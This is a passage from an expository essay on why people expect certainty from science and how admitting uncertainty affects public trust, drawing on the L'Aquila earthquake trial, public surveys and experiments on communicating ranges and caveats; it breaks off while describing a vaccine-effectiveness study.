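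### Why policy advisers are less dependable than surgeons

Officials may also expect too much because other experts are so reliable. Patients trust surgeons and passengers trust pilots, usually with good reason. Rayner and Sarewitz, in *Policy Making in the Post-Truth World*, argue that research on contested policy problems cannot deliver results as dependable as these, because it lacks three things:

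- **Control:** an engineer can test a wing in a wind tunnel, but nobody can isolate a national economy.
- **Fast learning:** a surgeon soon finds out whether an operation worked, while an adviser on nuclear waste may have to wait thousands of years.
- **Clear goals:** everyone on a plane wants it to land safely, but people disagree about how much risk from a chemical is acceptable.

The proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada lacked all three. Water seeping through the rock could eventually corrode the containers, so scientists tried to estimate how fast it moved. Over 30 years their estimates ranged from 0.1 to 40 millimetres a year. To narrow the range, they looked deep underground for chlorine-36, a rare isotope that nuclear tests had left on the surface. Finding it there would have meant water had travelled down some 300 metres in about 60 years. Three laboratories got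 contradictory results, and both supporters and opponents of the site could still find an estimate that suited them.

Weather forecasters are often wrong about a particular day, but people use their forecasts constantly and learn how far to trust them. Rayner and Sarewitz contrast this with computer models of Chesapeake Bay, on the American east coast. The programme that managed the bay used its models to claim that the water in the main part of the bay was steadily getting cleaner. In interviews in 1999, its employees said that tests of the water showed no such trend.

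Rayner and Sarewitz are less convincing about climate sensitivity, which they dismiss as an abstraction that decades of research have done little to pin down. The IPCC's 2021 range was half as wide as the range from 1979, and past temperature projections have mostly matched later measurements. An average can also be useful even if nobody experiences it, as life expectancy is to insurers.

Their claim that people often ask science to settle disputes about values is stronger. They doubt that another thousand studies of climate sensitivity would win over a conservative who opposes global governance. They are probably right about some people, although a finding of 1 °C or 6 °C would surely change many minds about how much to spend. When a dispute is really about who should bear a risk, more precise estimates may not end it, and either side can keep asking for more proof.

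### The L'Aquila earthquake

In the Italian city of L'Aquila, officials wanted reassurance that science could not give. Small earthquakes began in the area in October 2008, and more than 100 struck in March 2009. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician who believed he could predict earthquakes from radon gas, was alarming residents with warnings. On 30 March the regional civil protection service announced that it foresaw no more shocks, but a tremor of about magnitude 4 struck that afternoon.

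*Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) gives the clearest account of the sequence of events, based on over 1,100 pages of court documents. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, phoned a regional politician to complain about the announcement, saying that nobody should rule out more earthquakes. In the same call, he said he was sending the country's best experts to L'Aquila as a media exercise to "reassure and calm people". He told her in advance that they would say small tremors release energy and so prevent a big one, an idea most seismologists reject.

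Members of the Major Risks Commission, a government advisory body, met with two other scientists for an hour on the evening of 31 March. They agreed that nobody can predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger. Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, also said a big earthquake would strike L'Aquila sooner or later, and that the only defence was stronger buildings and better planning. The regional politician told the scientists she had to give people political answers. She closed the meeting by thanking them for statements that would let her reassure the public.

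Most of the public instead heard a television interview that Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had recorded before the meeting. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, he said that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger" because the tremors were discharging energy. He also recommended a glass of the local Montepulciano wine. Stations broadcast the interview after the meeting, and *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication* (2017) notes that at least two of them and a newspaper presented its content as the scientists' own announcement.

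At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six of the scientists with manslaughter, arguing that their reassurances had led 29 of the victims to stay indoors. In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had asked for, according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*.

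In his written reasons, which UPI (2013) quotes, Billi faulted the seven defendants for a poor assessment of the risk and for the false reassurance that resulted. Many scientists thought that he had convicted them for failing to predict an earthquake, but he wrote that science was not on trial for that failure. According to Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, Billi reasoned that if nobody can predict an earthquake, nobody can predict the absence of one either, so the defendants had no scientific basis for conveying certainty that the danger was small. Billi also thought that they should have considered how weak the city's buildings were and how many people lived in them.

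He then had to show that the reassurance had caused deaths. Relatives testified about how each victim had behaved during earlier tremors and after hearing about the meeting. He excluded some victims, including an elderly woman who was too frail to spend the night outside and whose roof collapsed too suddenly for her to escape.

In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists. Cartlidge (2015), in *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, reports that the judges called Billi's reasoning "uncertain and fallacious". The two courts disagreed on several points:

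| Question | Trial court, 2012 | Appeal court, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| How should a court judge the scientists? | By their legal duties to predict and prevent risks | By the science of the time, because the law was too vague |
| Was their assessment adequate? | No, it was superficial and ignored the buildings | Yes, it was scientifically correct |
| Who was responsible for what the public heard? | All seven defendants | Only the Civil Protection Department and its official |

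The appeal judges accepted that official reassurance had persuaded some people to stay indoors, but they blamed only De Bernardinis. They found his comments in the interview negligent and imprudent, upheld his conviction over 13 of the 29 deaths and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed his conviction and the scientists' acquittal on 20 November 2015. *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that the prosecutor at that hearing called the scientists' message neutral because they had said the chance of a major earthquake had neither risen nor fallen.

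Civil courts have since reached different results. One ordered the government to compensate victims' families because of De Bernardinis's reassurances, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*. ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024) reports that another court in 2024 upheld a ruling that the prime minister's office was not to blame for the deaths of seven young people.

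The higher courts were probably right not to send scientists to prison for what an official said before they had met. But the scientists' advice had faults. The appeal judges saw no reason to think that the tremors had raised the risk, but the seismologist Francesco Mulargia told Cartlidge that the judges' view was scientifically false. In his view, 99 in 100 such series of tremors do not lead to a major earthquake, but they are still an important warning sign. Imperiale and Vanclay accuse some of the scientists of helping, knowingly or naively, with a political stunt. On the evening of the meeting, Barberi and another of the experts each phoned Bertolaso to report that it had gone as instructed.

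If the chance of a major earthquake was about 1%, emptying a city of some 70,000 people for weeks would have been hard to justify, because by the flood rule the cost would have had to be less than 1% of the harm avoided. Going outside for a few hours after a strong tremor is much less disruptive, and several of the victims' families used to do it. This made more sense for people in a cracked old building than in a well-built new one, and an honest estimate would have let each household decide for itself. Tremors shook the city again late on 5 April, a few hours before the earthquake, and anyone who believed there was no danger had no reason to leave the house.

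## What people expect science to deliver

The officials in L'Aquila assumed that residents wanted reassurance more than the odds. Many experts hold a similar view of the public in general. For *The (Mis)understanding of Scientific Uncertainty?*, Landström, Hauxwell-Baldwin and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in Britain in 2010, including climate scientists, social scientists and civil servants. Sixteen of them thought that the public does not understand scientific uncertainty. Many said that people expect firm answers, and one said that people hear "uncertain" as "ignorant". The one who disagreed pointed out that people with almost no education handle probabilities when they bet on horses.

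None of the 17 experts researched how the public understands science, and none supported their view with a study or with their own dealings with the public. Landström and colleagues call this view a "folk theory", meaning a belief about society that a professional group shares without checking it. They found no research that directly addressed the question, so the experts might still have been right.

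### Four attitudes that people confuse

The claim that the public wants certainty from science can refer to several different attitudes:

| Attitude | What someone might say about a new vaccine |
|---|---|
| Science finds truth | Trials can show whether the vaccine works. |
| Scientific findings never change | Once trials have shown that it works, nobody will find otherwise. |
| Certainty should come before action | I won't have it until scientists are sure it is safe. |
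| Scientists deserve trust | The people running the trials are honest and know their job. |

A person can hold some of these expectations without the others. Peirce thought that research converges on the truth, but also that any current conclusion might be wrong. A patient can trust her doctor completely and accept a treatment the doctor calls a gamble. Someone who thinks scientists are corrupt may demand certainty for that reason. Only people who think that findings never change, or who won't act until scientists are certain, are asking for a guarantee.

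### How the public and scientists describe science

Dubova and Liu (2026), in *Everyone knows what science is…until you ask*, asked 92 scientists and 99 American adults how far they agreed with 18 descriptions of science, on a scale from 1 to 7. The descriptions came from philosophers, historians and scientists. For three of them, such as science as detective work, nearly everyone agreed and the planned statistical test was impossible. The two groups differed significantly on 14 of the other 15, including all of these:

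| Description of science | Public who agreed | Scientists who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A search for truth | 96% | 83% |
| Construction work, brick by brick | 87% | 64% |
| A battle against ignorance | 75% | 47% |
| A mirror of nature | 72% | 42% |
| Simplified representations of the world, like a map | 67% | 87% |
| Reading a book of nature | 60% | 30% |
| Creative improvisation | 43% | 59% |
| Constructing reality instead of discovering it | 19% | 42% |

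The public tended to prefer descriptions of science as an orderly method for discovering what is already there. A woman from Albany, New York, called science "something that is indisputable". Scientists added more reservations and agreed less with one another. The average correlation between two people's sets of answers was 0.37 among the public and 0.23 among scientists.

Dubova and Liu conclude that the public has an idealised view of science, almost as a machine for producing truths. Their results are good evidence that the people they asked think science finds truth, but much weaker evidence that they think findings never change, because none of the 18 descriptions of science mentions certainty or revision. Even the comparisons to building with bricks and to a mirror allow for error, since builders can replace a bad brick and a mirror can be dirty. At least 39% of the public respondents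 must have agreed both that science is a mirror and that it makes simplified representations (72% + 67% − 100%), so many of them can't have meant that science copies the world perfectly.

Some people may also have rejected the map because of the word "simplified". A man from Kansas objected that science is a "rigorous, empirical, and complex representation of the world", and another man said that science is often complicated and nuanced. Both seem to have taken "simplified" to mean easy, and neither claimed that scientific results are exact.

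The samples are small and unusual. The 30-point gap over the mirror has a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 43 points, which accounts only for chance. The members of the public came from Prolific, a paid research website whose American users tend to be younger, more educated and more liberal than the US population. Of the scientists, 91% were visitors to the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that often invites people because their work is creative and crosses disciplines. These visitors are probably more inclined than most scientists to favour improvisation and less inclined to favour the mirror.

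The gap also depends on which scientists are surveyed. Biologists' answers had an average correlation of 0.42 with the public's typical answers, compared with 0.18 for social scientists. A sample with more biologists and physicists would probably have given answers closer to the public's. Some people described how science works while others described how it ought to work, so two people with the same opinion could give different answers.

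### Whether people think findings change

PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), provides more direct evidence. In 2015, when science was its main subject, students also answered questions about the nature of scientific knowledge. Across OECD countries, about eight in ten agreed that ideas in science sometimes change, and about as many agreed that scientists sometimes change their minds about what is true. The OECD wants everyone to understand this, and in *PISA 2015 Results in Focus* (2018) its secretary-general lists it as part of being able to "think like a scientist".

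These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that most people think science is fixed, at least if the students kept their views as they grew up. But agreeing that ideas change in general is easier than saying which ones could change and why. Mueller and Reiners (2022), in *Pre-service Chemistry Teachers' Views about the Tentative and Durable Nature*, examined this in two studies of future chemistry teachers in Germany, with 50 and 56 participants. Most had inconsistent or only partly informed views. Many could not explain their ideas, and those who could mostly talked about theories.

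Someone who thinks theories change but facts and constants do not would probably agree with the PISA statements, yet might be shocked to learn that physicists had to correct Millikan's figure for the charge of the electron. So the PISA result shows that most students accept revision in principle, but it does not show that they expect it in the findings they rely on.

### Who wants definite answers

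*A desire for authoritative science?* (Post, Bienzeisler and Lohöfener, 2021) surveyed 1,513 people during Germany's first COVID-19 lockdown about what they wanted from scientists, journalists and politicians. The survey distinguished wanting definite information, such as what the experts say, from wanting to see different viewpoints and form an opinion.

People who wanted definite information, or who thought of scientific knowledge as fixed, tended to want scientists to dominate policy and journalists to report definite facts about the virus. People who wanted to form their own opinions preferred journalists to question both politicians and scientists, and they rejected the idea that scientists should dominate policy. *Performing publics of science in the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study based on interviews in six countries in Europe and Latin America, found a similar division. Interviewees who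 sought definite information saw science as stable and certain and were uncomfortable when scientists disagreed, while others took uncertainty for granted and judged for themselves which information was credible.

Different people therefore want different things from science. It is also unclear whether people want definite answers because they think science can supply them, or persuade themselves that science is certain because they badly need an answer.

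People can also want scientists in charge without thinking they are always right. In March 2020 Armin Laschet, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, responded to criticism that politicians had closed schools too late. He said virologists had told him closures would not help. A few weeks later he said virologists would not tell him what to decide, and social media users accused him of ignoring science. Some of his critics may have expected certainty from the virologists, but others may just have thought that virologists would make better guesses than he would.

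Many Germans were also willing to rely on science they considered incomplete. *An anchor in troubled times* reports an April 2020 survey in which 38% of Germans agreed that science did not yet properly understand the coronavirus, 37% disagreed, and 89% agreed that scientists' knowledge was important for slowing its spread. At least 27% must have agreed with both statements, so they did not think scientists had to understand the virus properly before their knowledge was worth using.

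The best evidence on how beliefs about science affect people's response to uncertainty comes from two experiments on climate change. *Unquestioned Answers or Unanswered Questions* (Rabinovich and Morton, 2012) compared people who saw science as a search for absolute truth with people who saw it as a debate. The paper called the debate view Kuhnian, after Thomas Kuhn, the historian who described how scientists abandon one framework for another. Participants read messages about climate risks that expressed more or less uncertainty, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act on them.

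In two experiments, Rabinovich and Morton found that messages with high uncertainty were more persuasive to people who saw science as a debate than to people who saw it as a search for absolute truth. People with the debate view were even more willing to act after a very uncertain message than after a less uncertain one. The researchers measured people's existing beliefs about science in one experiment and influenced those beliefs beforehand in the other. They found the same pattern in both, so the beliefs probably help cause the response.

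Saying one is willing to act is easier than acting, and many people already have strong opinions about climate change. Many people who think scientists look for the truth would not say that scientists find absolute truth. So although 96% of the members of the public surveyed by Dubova and Liu called science a search for truth, combining that figure with this result does not show that nearly everyone dislikes uncertain messages.

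### What schools teach about certainty

People may expect guarantees partly because of how they learn science. Covitt and Anderson (2022) point out in *Untangling Trustworthiness and Uncertainty in Science* that a typical journal article devotes only a small part of its length to its conclusions. Much of the rest is about uncertainty: what was unknown before, how large the errors might be, and what remains to be done. Once a finding is well established, scientists stop qualifying it. For example, a physicist who uses the rule that force equals mass times acceleration does not need to cite Newton.

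School textbooks contain almost only established findings, so students see the conclusions without the doubts that once surrounded them. That is appropriate for Newton's law, but an adult who learned science this way may expect the same firmness from research on a new virus, which is much closer to what appears in journals than in textbooks. News stories that leave out caveats would strengthen that expectation.

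Dubova and Liu's results fit this explanation, since the public's views were closest to those of biologists and physicists, whose subjects supply many of the standard examples in school. But natural scientists tend to believe more strongly than social scientists that science describes reality as it is, which could produce the same pattern. A proper test would give similar classes textbooks that either include or omit the uncertainty, then ask the students years later what they expect from new research. The PISA answers suggest that textbooks have not convinced most students that scientific ideas never change.

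Teachers could also pass on their own views. Mueller and Reiners found that the future teachers' ideas were hard to change, and that discussing how scientific knowledge changes unsettled some of these teachers. They did not observe them teaching, so their studies cannot show how much pupils pick up from their teachers.

Many countries' curricula say pupils should learn that scientific knowledge is tentative, meaning open to revision. Some education researchers worry that pupils will take this as a reason to distrust it. William Cobern wants teachers to put equal emphasis on how durable much of the knowledge is. Douglas Allchin argues that just knowing that science can change doesn't help anybody make a decision. He wants pupils to study real cases, old and new, to learn how to judge whether a claim is reliable. Michael Clough suggests asking pupils how tentative and how durable a piece of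 knowledge is.

Allchin's objection seems right. A pupil who learns only that all science is tentative has no way to tell that the circulation of the blood is more certain than last week's psychology study, and may fall into what Yudkowsky called the fallacy of gray, treating all uncertain claims as equally uncertain. Answering Clough's question requires the pupil to distinguish such claims, and is closer to what scientists do when they attach a probability to a claim.

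### Technology, authority and the wish for an answer

People also encounter science through its products. Phones and aeroplanes work almost every time, so people could naturally infer that the science behind them is just as dependable. Rayner and Sarewitz made a similar point about officials who compare policy advisers with surgeons and pilots.

Engineers get reliable products out of uncertain estimates by leaving a margin for error. If an engineer designs a bridge to carry twice the heaviest expected load, it will stand even if she has overestimated its strength by 40%. The people who drive across see only that it stands. Mueller and Reiners mention the physicist Mano Singham, who calls it the "Great Paradox of Science" that such successful technology can come from knowledge nobody can prove absolutely. Safety margins partly explain this. It is plausible that working technology makes people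 expect certainty from research, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Yudkowsky proposes a different cause in *Absolute Authority*, another January 2008 essay. He imagines someone objecting that scientists changed their minds about gravity, so they might change them about evolution tomorrow. In his view, people who grow up with supposedly infallible authorities learn to treat claims like commands, which they have to obey, or suggestions, which they can ignore. When a scientist admits that she might be wrong, they hear a suggestion and feel free to believe whatever they prefer.

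This would explain why some people treat a 1% chance of error the same as a 50% chance. Yudkowsky gives no data for it, though, and people who reason this way about evolution presumably still check the weather forecast, which nobody presents as infallible. One expert interviewed by Landström and colleagues had noticed the same inconsistency, saying that everybody accepts that nobody knows what interest rates will do next month, but policymakers and journalists seem to stop accepting such uncertainty when the question is scientific. If so, they can handle uncertainty elsewhere, and the problem is what they believe about science.

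Psychologists and economists have studied a general tendency to prefer known odds to unknown ones. In 1961 the American analyst Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, one containing 50 red and 50 black balls and the other containing 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player draws a ball from one urn and wins if it matches a named colour. Most people prefer the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour is named. No set of probabilities justifies this, because if red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, black must have more.

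This preference for known probabilities over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion, and experimenters have found it many times. It only partly explains why the public dislikes scientific uncertainty, although people often cite it as the reason. Someone who picks the urn with 50 red balls has accepted a gamble that she will lose half the time. Ambiguity aversion gives her a reason to prefer "a 10% chance of flooding" to "flooding is possible", but not to demand a promise that the town will stay dry.

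The need for closure is closer to a wish for guarantees. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues define it as a desire for any definite answer to a question, rather than confusion and ambiguity. The need varies from person to person, and experimenters can increase it through time pressure. The need for closure may be one reason many Germans wanted definite information in April 2020, although Post and colleagues did not measure it.

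Researchers have therefore tested the general tendencies much more thoroughly than their connection with science. Rabinovich and Morton's experiments show what can happen when people expect absolute truth, but not where that expectation comes from. The evidence on schooling, technology and authority is mostly indirect.

### What the trust surveys measure

The main questions in the large surveys of trust in science published in 2026 were not about whether the public can accept uncertainty, although people often cite such surveys in arguments about it.

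Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 American adults. In it, 77% were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's interest, down from 87% in April 2020. The question is about scientists' motives, so someone who thinks scientists are well-meaning but often mistaken could give the same answer as someone who thinks they are always right.

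Republicans' confidence in scientists fell by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021, while Democrats' confidence hardly changed over the longer run. In the latest survey, 65% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence. Both groups lived through the same changes in official advice about COVID-19. If Americans had lost confidence simply because scientists turned out to be uncertain, Democrats should have lost some too, unless far fewer of them had expected certainty.

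Wellcome (2026), a British foundation that funds health research, drew on a much larger survey of more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. The vaccine alliance Gavi's *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind* (2026) gives the trend for the 108 countries that took part in all three rounds:

| Year | At least some trust in science | Little or no trust in science |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 77% | 13% |
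| 2020 | 80% | 13% |
| 2025 | 72% | 19% |

Trust was highest in 2020, when scientists knew far less about COVID-19 than they did later. This counts against the idea that people withdraw their trust whenever scientists cannot offer certainty, although hopes for a vaccine may also have raised trust. In 2025, 39% of people living comfortably trusted science "a lot", compared with 20% of those struggling financially. A Wellcome official said that the survey shows where trust has fallen but not why. One African research leader thought that people had lost trust because science was not solving their problems, which has little to do with certainty.

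In May 2026, a survey by King's College London and Sense About Science asked 4,262 British adults to choose up to four actions that would make them trust scientists more. According to Research Agenda's *Data* (2026), 31% chose scientists explaining the uncertainties in current knowledge. This came third out of nine, behind correcting misinformation (45%) and explaining how research improves ordinary people's lives (44%). The other 69% may just have cared more about other things, so the result doesn't show that hearing about uncertainty would put them off. People are also not always good at predicting what would change their minds.

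Overall, 63% gave scientists at least seven out of ten for trust. But only 34% had high trust in scientists who work for private companies, and 42% in those who work for government. These differences probably reflect suspicion of the employers, since a chemist's measurement does not become less certain when she takes a job in industry. Nearly half (46%) thought that scientists won't publish results their funders dislike.

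People who trust scientists can still doubt what they hear about science if they distrust newspapers and social media. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) cites another British survey in which only 40% thought that the science information they hear is "generally true".

The King's survey also included the statement that when scientists form a hypothesis "they are just guessing". Research Agenda reports that 21% agreed, 24% disagreed, and 55% either said neither or did not know. This suggests that many people have no firm view of how scientists reach their conclusions. If so, their answers about certainty could depend heavily on the wording of the question. The result does not show what people think of tested conclusions, because a hypothesis is where research starts.

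## How trust responds to admitted uncertainty and to changed conclusions

Some people in the King's College survey said that hearing about uncertainties would make them trust scientists more. But officials and health experts sometimes avoid mentioning uncertainty because they fear it will breed mistrust, according to *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications* (Wegwarth, Wagner and colleagues, 2020). Doctors rarely mention it either. Brown, de Barra and Earp (2022), in *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness*, cite a study of 1,057 consultations in which doctors discussed uncertainty for 1% of basic decisions and 17% of complex ones.

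The philosopher Onora O'Neill has suggested that openness might build trust rather than reduce it. Van der Bles and colleagues, who mention her suggestion in their 2019 review, found too few experiments to settle the question, so they ran their own.

### Ranges and vague caveats

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, report four online experiments and one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), while others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust on a seven-point scale:

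| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The estimate and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The estimate and a vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain, but the differences in trust between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. The vague caveat lowered trust in both the number and the writers.

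Van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four experiments, which had 4,249 participants in total. They found that giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of individual answers) and trust in the source by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. A vague caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21.

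If we randomly pick one person who saw only the estimate and another who also saw a range, the first will trust the number more about 54% of the time, assuming the answers follow bell curves. If the range had no effect, this would be 50%. With a vague caveat instead of a range, it is about 65%.

A small fall in trust in the number may be appropriate. Someone who thought officials had counted every unemployed person should trust the figure a little less on learning that it is an estimate. It would be more worrying if people lost trust in the statisticians for admitting this, but they hardly did when the estimate came with a range.

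Halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Without context, readers probably could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow. That protects the statisticians' reputation, but it also suggests that many readers learn little from the range.

The format sometimes mattered. In one experiment, "116,000 (±99,000)" significantly lowered trust in the number, but giving the same range as "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not. In the next experiment, neither format significantly lowered trust. Calling a figure "estimated" had no effect on trust because readers did not notice that the word expressed uncertainty.

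The BBC experiment ran in a live article about unemployment in October 2019. Some readers saw that the rate had risen to 3.9%, some to "an estimated 3.9%", and some also saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as the others did. With only about 500 people per version, the experiment could have missed a drop in trust of a tenth of a standard deviation. People who stop to answer a survey on the BBC website may also be more trusting than most.

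Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, made the same comparison with a more frightening subject, COVID-19. Between March and May 2020, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague caveat significantly lowered trust in the people who produced the figure, by 0.12 points.

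They also tested forecasts on 2,309 people in the United Kingdom. Some read that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. The range had no significant effect on trust, and neither did a range around the current number of deaths. However, people who saw a range did not rate the figures as less certain than people who saw none did, so some of them may have kept their trust because they ignored the range.

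### Informing people and persuading them

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested a much bigger change than adding a range to a message. They rewrote official texts to cover both risks and benefits, state the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings.

In April 2021, researchers gave 1,959 unvaccinated British adults either a National Health Service website text that described COVID-19 vaccines as safe and effective or a balanced rewrite of it. Average trust in the information was almost the same, at 5.28 out of 7 for the original and 5.39 for the rewrite. In a second experiment, 1,034 adults read about plans for a nuclear power station and trusted the balanced text slightly more than the persuasive one (4.92 against 4.70).

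In both experiments, vaccine sceptics trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one. The 14% of participants keenest on vaccines trusted the persuasive text slightly more, although they trusted both highly.

However, people who read the persuasive text about nuclear power were more willing to support the new power station, even though they trusted the text less. Trust and support are therefore different, and an official who says that openness reduces trust may really be worried about losing support for a policy. Which vaccine text people read made no significant difference to how many intended to get vaccinated. The rewrites changed so much at once that the experiments cannot show how much of the effect came from admitting uncertainty.

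Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) propose a general explanation in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. They expected people to dislike a caveat more when the evidence agrees with their beliefs. This makes sense, since a caveat weakens a supporter's case but lets an opponent see that the experts have not ignored the other side.

Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern in their experiment on immigration, where supporters and opponents of immigration reacted alike to the caveats. But the article they used said both that net migration from the European Union was the lowest since 2013 and that it was still adding to the population. This evidence did not clearly favour either side, so the experiment was not a good test of the idea.

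### When uncertainty does lower trust

Some studies have found that giving even a range reduces trust. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. People who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number did. Kreps and Kriner concluded that a range may be more honest but comes "at a cost of eroding public confidence".

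Their result may differ from the British ones for several reasons. Kreps and Kriner asked about scientists in general, whereas Kerr and colleagues asked about the people who had produced the number. Americans were also arguing fiercely about the pandemic forecasts, and Kreps and Kriner found that politicians' criticism of the forecasts affected trust, with criticism from Democrats damaging it more than criticism from Republicans. The use of forecasts is unlikely to fully explain the difference, because Kerr and colleagues also used a forecast of deaths.

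Disagreement among experts damages trust more consistently. In an experiment described in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), people who read conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer trusted scientists less than people who read consistent findings did. The drop was larger when researchers or studies contradicted one another than when a single source changed its guidance.

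Readers have a good reason to react this way. If one expert says that red meat causes cancer and another says that it does not, at least one of them is wrong, and readers usually can't tell which. But two experts who estimate that a drug lowers blood pressure by 3 to 7 points and by 4 to 8 points can both be right, because their ranges overlap.

Drawing largely on a 2020 review by Gustafson and Rice, Gretton and Mastroianni separate disagreement from gaps in knowledge and from numerical uncertainty. The experiments on vague caveats and on poor evidence suggest two further categories:

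| What a scientist might say about a new drug | Usual effect on trust |
|---|---|
| It lowers blood pressure by 5 points, with a range of 3 to 7. | None, or a small drop in trust in the number |
| It lowers blood pressure by 5 points, but it could be more or less. | A clear drop for the number, sometimes a small one for the scientist |
| We have not yet studied anyone over 70. | Mixed, often none and sometimes a rise |
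| The evidence for this is of low quality. | A drop |
| Other experts think that it does not work. | Usually a drop |

In an experiment using news articles about cancer research, college students rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy when the scientist mentioned the study's limits. When the experiment was repeated with people recruited in shopping malls, only the journalist gained trust. But too strong a caveat can reduce trust. In a German experiment, a scientist lost trust by saying that an estimate of how many people get long COVID was "of limited significance", which comes close to telling people to ignore it.

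*Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) reports three experiments with 6,489 people, who reacted more strongly when the evidence was described as poor. The drop in trust for low-quality evidence is hardly a failure of communication, since telling people how good the evidence is would be pointless if they trusted weak and strong evidence equally.

Sorting uncertainty by type explains much of the conflict between studies, but not all of it. According to the table, Kreps and Kriner's range should have been nearly harmless. The width of a range and the speaker's reputation can also matter. In an experiment on the side effects of an acne drug, a messenger who gave a range seemed less credible than one who gave a single figure. However, a local clinic could give a narrow range without losing credibility, while a drug company could not.

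### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

An expert can be confident about an uncertain estimate. A forecaster who says "there is a 57% chance of rain" may be quite sure that 57% is the right figure.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested how people respond to unsure advisers and to uncertain advice in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In many of the studies, people predicted the results of sports matches with an adviser's help. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), some advisers began with "I am not sure, but I think", while others simply gave their advice. The advice itself was either certain ("The Chicago Cubs will win this game") or uncertain ("There is a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs will win this game").

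People rated advisers lower for saying they were not sure. But they rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice, whether it gave a percentage, a range or a statement that one team was "more likely" to win. When they had to choose between two advisers, most chose the one who gave uncertain advice. The exception was the word "probably", which people disliked from advisers who otherwise seemed confident.

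INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that people also preferred advice with higher probabilities, such as 73% or 85%, to advice with probabilities close to 50%. This is a problem for an honest forecaster when a contest is even, because a higher figure would make her forecast less accurate.

People can like an adviser without following the advice, so the two researchers later measured whether people followed it. In Gaertig and Simmons (2023), *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, 17,615 people across 12 studies made their own predictions and then saw an adviser's best guess. For an American football game, the guess might be 45 total points. Half the participants also saw the uncertainty around the guess, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and in most of the studies they chose between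 submitting their own prediction and the adviser's.

In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the adviser more when they saw the interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. One possible reason is that an interval lets people check their own guess. Someone who had predicted 70 points can see that the adviser considers this unlikely, which they could not tell from the figure of 45 alone. Most of these participants were sports fans playing for a few dollars, and fans know that matches are unpredictable. They might have reacted differently if they had expected a definite answer, as some of the people in the previous section did.

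In nine studies with 2,784 participants, *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) found that people often trusted claims less when they were marked as "certain" than when they were stated plainly.

### When the conclusion changes

Most of these experiments measured trust within minutes, before anyone could find out whether the estimate was right. A caveat may do more for trust later, if the estimate turns out to be wrong.

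In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. The other half heard that it was 50% to 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that, according to the best new research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

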